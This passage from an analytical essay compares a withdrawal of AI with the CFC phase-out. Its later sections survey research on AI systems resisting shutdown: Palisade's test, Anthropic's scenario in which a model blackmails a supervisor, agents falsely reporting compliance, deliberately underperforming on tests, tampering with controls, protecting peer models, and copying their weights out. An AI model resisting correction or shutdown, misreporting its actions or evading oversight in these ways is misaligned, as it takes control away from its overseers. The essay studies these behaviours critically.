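Users' attachment can also protect a harmful model from withdrawal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety problem. This can happen without any plan on the model's part, because developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, and people defend what they like. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators have to act before attachment spreads, because once it has, a company may keep a harmful model running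 longer than it otherwise would.

Developers can make retirement less painful. 量子位 contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which promised in 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, and which left Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it. A developer withdrawing a dangerous model could keep a locked copy but could not leave the model available. Publishing the weights of GPT-4o, as many campaigners want, would make the model impossible to withdraw.

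So far, users attached to an AI model have delayed one model's retirement by six months. Such users might matter more if a government withdrew all general-purpose AI, because people who had lost a companion would oppose the withdrawal alongside businesses that had lost a tool. Neither group would have a newer model to move to.

### Rivalry between states

CFCs had military uses, such as cleaning the electronics in weapons, but giving them up did not make a country weaker. AI already helps armies choose targets, and governments expect it to matter more in future wars. A state that withdrew AI while a rival kept it might fear losing a war.

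A simple model with invented numbers shows how this changes the choice. Suppose a state assigns a value of 2 to both it and its rival withdrawing AI, 0 to both keeping it, 3 to being the only one to keep it, and −5 to being the only one to withdraw it. Let *p* be the chance that AI still in use in either state causes a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 10.

| | Rival withdraws AI | Rival keeps AI |
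|---|---|---|
| **State withdraws AI** | 2 | −5 − 10*p* |
| **State keeps AI** | 3 − 10*p* | −10*p* |

If *p* is below 10%, the state does better by keeping AI whatever its rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both keep it, although both would prefer that neither did. If *p* is above 10%, the state does better by withdrawing AI only if its rival does too. The two governments then need a reliable way to check on each other more than they need persuading of the danger.

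A country that gave up CFCs alone would have lost almost nothing, so the United States could ban most CFC aerosols in 1978 without waiting for other countries.

The model treats *p*, the probability of danger, as known, but two governments may disagree about it. A government that estimates the danger at 2% will see a rival's claim of 20% as an attempt to slow it down.

### Trade measures against a large country

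In the model, a trade penalty of *t*, like the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members, reduces the value of being the only large state to keep AI to 3 − 10*p* − *t*. Even if *p* is zero, a penalty above 1 makes withdrawal the better choice. But the penalty works only if the rival has joined the treaty and can impose it, so it has no effect in the right-hand column, where both large states are outside the treaty.

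The Montreal Protocol's members never had to use trade measures against a superpower. The United States made and consumed about a third of the world's CFCs, according to the Stimson Center, and it was among the countries pressing for the treaty. The trade measures worked on smaller producers that needed access to the members' markets. India worried about depending on richer countries for the new technology, and the promise of technology and money helped persuade it to join.

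The most likely holdouts on AI withdrawal are the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China. American limits on advanced chips are already something like a trade measure against China. They have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, but Moonshot still released an open-weight model about two months behind the best closed ones. The limits had gaps, so tighter ones might do more. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of the rare-earth metals that many industries need.

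A coalition against the United States would have one strong source of leverage, because American developers depend on Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, and the Netherlands is an American ally in NATO, so neither is likely to use that leverage to make the United States give up a technology it considers vital to its defence.

Deciding which goods to restrict would also be hard. The Montreal Protocol allowed for limits on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. In 1993 its members concluded that such limits were not feasible. Nearly everything made with AI is like those circuit boards, since a car or a contract carries no trace of the model that helped design or draft it.

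Paying opponents to accept withdrawal would also achieve little. Donors had given the Multilateral Fund $5 billion by November 2023, while Anthropic's share offering valued that one company at $1.5 trillion, 300 times as much. An AI fund could cost much less than $1.5 trillion, because the Multilateral Fund paid poorer countries for the extra cost of switching, not for the lost value of their chemical companies. But grants would do little to persuade the United States or China, which want AI for benefits that a grant can't replace.

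Trade measures could still be useful if the United States and China both wanted a limit, because together they could probably impose it on almost everyone else. The measures would spread a US-Chinese agreement to other countries, as they spread the ozone treaty, but they could not create that agreement.

### Support for slowing AI down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Yiwen Wu notes that signatories had to prove where they worked, so the letter is good evidence of concern inside the companies. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers and could lose money if development slowed, which makes their support more persuasive than that of people with nothing to lose.

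Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that governments be able to block risky training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

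DuPont's history suggests that both motives can be present at once. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals. A rule that binds every developer costs it much less, and it may gain if newcomers find the rule harder to meet. This self-interest would not make the rule a bad one, just as DuPont's profits did not make the CFC ban a mistake.

But slowing down is much easier for these companies to support than withdrawal. They could keep selling their current models, and their users and armies would keep the systems they already use. Amodei opposes even a general pause. The leaders' statements therefore show that the industry may accept limits on future models, but they don't show that it would give up existing ones.

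Public opinion also favours regulation over removal. In the campaign for the American elections of November 2026, candidates from both parties raised job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly while those favouring safety did well. It expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely, though any bill would still need Trump's signature. A government could meet most of the voters' complaints with rules on particular uses of AI or on where companies build data centres, without withdrawing any models.

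## AI systems that act against their own withdrawal

A CFC leaks out of an old refrigerator at the same rate whether or not a government plans to ban it. Companies may make the chemical illegally and owners may hoard it, but the chemical itself doesn't respond to the plan, whereas a capable AI system might. Many organisations now run models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use tools to send emails, change files or run programs. An agent that handles a company's email could come across a memo about its own replacement, and its tools might let it interfere with the plan.

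Model weights on a disk are as passive as a cylinder of Freon, so this difference from chemicals applies only to AI systems that are running and have some way to act. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by such a system that hinders people from stopping or replacing it. The term doesn't imply that the system fears anything. If resistance is possible, the long notice that makes a phase-out easier for people also gives the system time to prepare.

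### The argument from goals

The usual argument for expecting resistance does not assume a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine can rarely achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. Even a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid the off switch, in an example from his colleague in the field Stuart Russell. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets the argument out in three steps:

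1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent has a better chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. Trying to keep running includes avoiding shutdown.

Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, the agent does best by staying on in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in 2021: where shutdown rules out every other outcome, most reward functions (the rules that score outcomes for an agent) favour avoiding it.

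Thorstad does not think this shows that dangerous systems would be hard to stop. An agent may have several goals, perhaps including respect for what people want. Staying on could help with its other goals but conflict with that one. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so an agent about to cause one would often have a reason to stop.

He also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. People also seldom make an urgent request to shut down unless they have seen something wrong, so the request is itself evidence of a problem.

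The mathematical results depend on how training selects goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, even one that scores new situations strangely. Thorstad replies that models generalise better than this, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

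These are good objections to the claim that nearly any system would resist. They are less reassuring about withdrawal in general, because Thorstad is concerned with systems about to cause an existential catastrophe. A government might instead withdraw a model because it flatters vulnerable users or discriminates against job applicants. Keeping such a model running would interfere little with most goals it might have, and its inputs might contain no evidence that anything was wrong.

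Developers might also be able to design AI systems without the incentive. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving systems the final goal of being shut down. The main worry is that such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, for instance by threatening to do harm, though Goldstein considers this manageable. Thorstad describes another approach, in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference about how long a game lasted. These agents did well for whatever time they had, but they often passed up the chance to prolong a game and collect more coins. The loss grows with the number of coins a longer game offers. A company might not accept similar losses from an agent that manages year-long projects.

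### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would do better to leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action worth *u* to the person it works for. The robot's only aim is to do what is good for that person, but it is unsure whether *u* is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person stop it.

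Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that *u* is +10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. If it acts at once, the expected payoff is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If it defers to a person who knows *u* and always decides correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected payoff is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working: the person prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases, which is a gain of 4 on average.

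People make mistakes, though. Let *e* be the chance that the person stops a good action or allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is still better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 40%. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, and the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

Now let *q* be the robot's confidence that the action is good. Acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*e*, so deferring is better than acting only if 1 − *q* is greater than *e*. In other words, the robot should defer only if it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. With a person who errs 5% of the time, the payoffs are:

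| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain about *u* gains nothing from the person's judgement, so even a small chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. If the person never erred, the robot would be indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that we would sometimes want a robot not to defer to a person, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone should not give the child an off switch.

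The result also changes when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. The assistant knows which operating system version the code works on, but only the person knows which version the computer runs. In games like this, the assistant's best choice is sometimes to act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

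The off-switch game suggests that developers should build systems that remain unsure of their objectives, but this assumes that the system aims to do what is good for the person. A system with some other goal learns nothing useful about that goal from the person's decision, and being switched off is only a loss to it.

Withdrawing a whole class of models raises a further problem, because the order reveals little about any one of them. Suppose a government thinks one in five models above some capability level is dangerous, can't tell which, and withdraws them all. A model that considered only its own case might value staying in operation at +10 if it is safe and −10 if it is dangerous. The expected value is +6, so it would have a reason to resist. If the value in the dangerous case were −100, the expected value would be −12 and it would have a reason to comply. A system with good aims might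 therefore accept a broad withdrawal meant to prevent a catastrophe but oppose one meant to prevent moderate harm.

### Palisade's shutdown test and the reply to it

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether thirteen AI models would resist being shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

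Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above every other instruction.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar but stricter test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, and ran each version 1,000 times.

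| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning that a shutdown notice might come | 7% |
| A notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the maths | 100% |

The clarified instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. Gemini's written reasoning supported the explanation. In 89% of the cases where Gemini had been warned and still failed to comply, that reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

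This is strong evidence that most of the resistance in Palisade's test came from conflicting instructions. But the DeepMind researchers did not test Grok 4, which had shown the most resistance. They also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own, so compliance can depend on small differences in wording. They regard the original finding as a warning about accidents, since nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an agent will meet.

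One commenter on the post objected that, even on this explanation, the model behaved as the argument from goals predicts: it had a task, recognised that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and acted on that. Clearer instructions suppressed the behaviour in this case, but people can't anticipate every such case. A defender of the post replied that a system is much less dangerous if it takes its goal from its instructions and obeys a rule that people have put above that goal. If so, a government could require every developer to include such a rule, but this would not help if training had given the system goals of its own that outweighed its instructions.

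### Blackmail in a fictional company

Ambiguous instructions explain less of the behaviour in Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, its term for agents working against the organisation that uses them. Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 pm. In many runs, Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The rate was 96%, according to ice-ice-bear (2026), a personal technology blog.

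A comment under the DeepMind post quotes Anthropic's finding that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. Some models distrusted what the company said about the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

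Critics also object that the scenario is contrived. A model might recognise a test, or play the scheming computer that the story seems to call for. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of this by Anthropic. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it took the situation to be real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Both rates are far below 96%, so the conditions were presumably different. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, tests will tend to understate how often it misbehaves in real use.

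The idea that models were playing a part has better support. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude faced an unfamiliar dilemma and had tools to act with, it fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the researchers gave it a different name. This explains why the behaviour arises, but an agent acting out a story can still do damage if its tools are real.

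Training may offer a remedy. On three tests that included blackmail, training an older Claude model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation.

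A score of zero is less reassuring if the developer trained the model on cases similar to those in the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

### Broader tests in 2026

Two larger studies in 2026 tested many models in a wider range of situations. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used seven routine office and computing tasks rather than dramatic threats. In one, the agent had to save a model's training run before a cost limit ended it. It could ask for an extension or take a shortcut by tampering with the controls. Across ten models, agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. Blocking the legitimate route raised the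 rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This figure is a good estimate of how often agents took shortcuts in ordinary work, but not of how often they resisted shutdown. Some of the tasks involved money or computing quotas instead, and in some versions the instructions permitted the shortcut.

Zhang and colleagues studied decisions that affect the agent itself. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person asked an agent to do something such as shut down, accept monitoring, report its own error or hand its work to a replacement. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the change as self-preservation. Fifteen models showed it in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all runs, the change never happened.

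The rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 was at 61%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, so knowing a model's developer is not enough to predict its rate. The definition is broad enough to inflate some of these figures. In 43% of the cases counted toward its rate, Haiku handed the decision back to the person, which is often sensible. Without those cases, its rate would be about 35%.

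Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when the scenario required them to give up access or computing power. They resisted shutdown at a middling rate. Outright refusal was less common than false compliance. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. An official who relied on an agent's report that it had stopped could easily be misled.

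The study also tested whether agents were protecting themselves. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when it would not. When the agents faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which resistance blocked the change fell from 24% to 12%. But agents objected to a cost cut in 64% of runs when it would remove an ordinary software tool, compared with 51% when it would remove the agent itself. Much of the apparent self-preservation may therefore be reluctance to let any useful work stop.

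Contrived scenarios could still account for part of these results, but telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. The difference from the 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices* probably has more to do with how much pressure the agents faced and what counted as resistance. Zhang and colleagues deliberately combined several pressures and counted delay, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used calmer settings and counted only specific actions. Both studies found large differences between models, which suggests that training can reduce resistance and that a government can't assume every developer has trained for this.

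### Models that judge or protect other models

A government might want AI systems to help with a withdrawal, for example by assessing which models are dangerous or finding and deleting copies. Migliarini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models judge their own replacement fairly. They showed a model the same performance figures twice, once casting it as the system in use and once as the proposed successor. A biased model finds the improvement too small when it is the system in use but large enough when it is the successor. Zhang and colleagues report that this bias was strongest when the successor was only slightly better.

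Models may also protect one another. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by giving the other system better marks than it deserved. The prompt had not mentioned protecting peers, as the lead researcher, Dawn Song, points out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The rates reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other system had a record of cooperating.

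A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models, though one model's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The models protected the employee about as much, so the effect probably does not come from a particular loyalty to other AIs. A government would still have to check the models' assessments, because inflated marks are equally inaccurate whether the motive is kindness or loyalty.

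The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can also cooperate outside a shutdown experiment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how a test was scored. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The agents were acting outside their limits, but they were not resisting retirement.

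### Routine retirement and Anthropic's commitments

Developers regularly retire models, and no model in ordinary use is known to have prevented its own retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models to make room for new ones. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the opposition came from its users.

This record is reassuring about how withdrawal works now, but it is only weak evidence about whether an AI system would resist. A chatbot normally runs only when someone sends it a message, and it has no access to the servers used to retire it. To retire the model, the developer stops passing requests to it, as OpenAI's central halt system does for research models. Retirement would be a harder test if the model were an agent that had spent months managing those servers and had read the plan to replace it.

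Anthropic has begun to treat retirement as a possible safety problem. It has promised to keep the weights of released models and of models in significant internal use, a commitment that Häggström's *On model weight preservation* dates to 4 November 2025. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a record of its answers. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company cites risks to safety and to the models' welfare, as well as drawbacks for users and researchers.

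*SurvAIval* gives some support to the policy of keeping a withdrawn model's weights, since agents resisted less when they faced restriction instead of deletion. But a promise to keep the weights works only if the model treats it as true, and some models in the blackmail study dismissed the company's assurances. If the developer withdrew the model because it was dangerous, keeping the weights also leaves the developer with one more copy to guard.

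### Dependence, copying and resistance

Resistance by AI systems would be more serious if people already depended on them. In one pair of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent showed self-preservation in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. It had a reasonable point in the second case, because someone should save the notes first. An organisation that relies on an agent will often have given it irreplaceable information and wide access to its systems, so the agent would have a reason to delay its removal and the means to do so. Staff who want to keep the agent may readily accept its arguments.

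A single escaped copy can be enough to defeat a withdrawal. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a copy of its weights out before shutdown. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. The chances would not really be independent, because agents that share weights tend to behave alike, so a good defence might stop them all and a single weakness might let many through.

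Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which agents facing shutdown copied themselves to another server. No withdrawn model is known to have escaped this way. A copy outside an experiment would need chips to run on, so it would probably need money or human help, and people who wanted to keep the model could supply both.

Resistance would also depend on what is being withdrawn. A developer that withdraws one model can use people and other models to supervise the process, provided it checks that those models are not protecting the one it is withdrawing. Ending one kind of use should reduce the pressure to resist because the system keeps running, but it may also mean taking away access, the change that agents in *SurvAIval* resisted most often. Withdrawing general-purpose AI would give every capable system the same reason to resist, and people would eventually have to complete the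 withdrawal without help from any of them.

### Losing control without any resistance

People could also lose the ability to withdraw AI even if every system obeyed every order to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that small, individually sensible decisions to rely on AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government, without any sudden advance in capability or hostile system. Companies and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, companies and states have less reason to do what people want.

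Suppose a state gets most of its tax from companies staffed by AI, and its civil servants use AI to draft laws and assess their effects. Parliament would still have the legal power to withdraw the systems, and the systems might comply. But the state would immediately lose most of its tax revenue and much of its ability to govern, so parliament would be very unlikely to vote for withdrawal.

CFCs created some dependence of this kind, but only in particular industries. They played no part in preparing ministers' briefings on a ban, and governments did not need the chemicals to meet and decide on one.

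*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. The objection is fair, because wars, shortages, public opposition or disappointing technology could interrupt that progress, and governments can change course. In 2026 the US Defense Department was still able to remove Claude against the wishes of many staff, though only by switching to other AI models. But gradual disempowerment would produce no single incident to alert people, since each step would look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.
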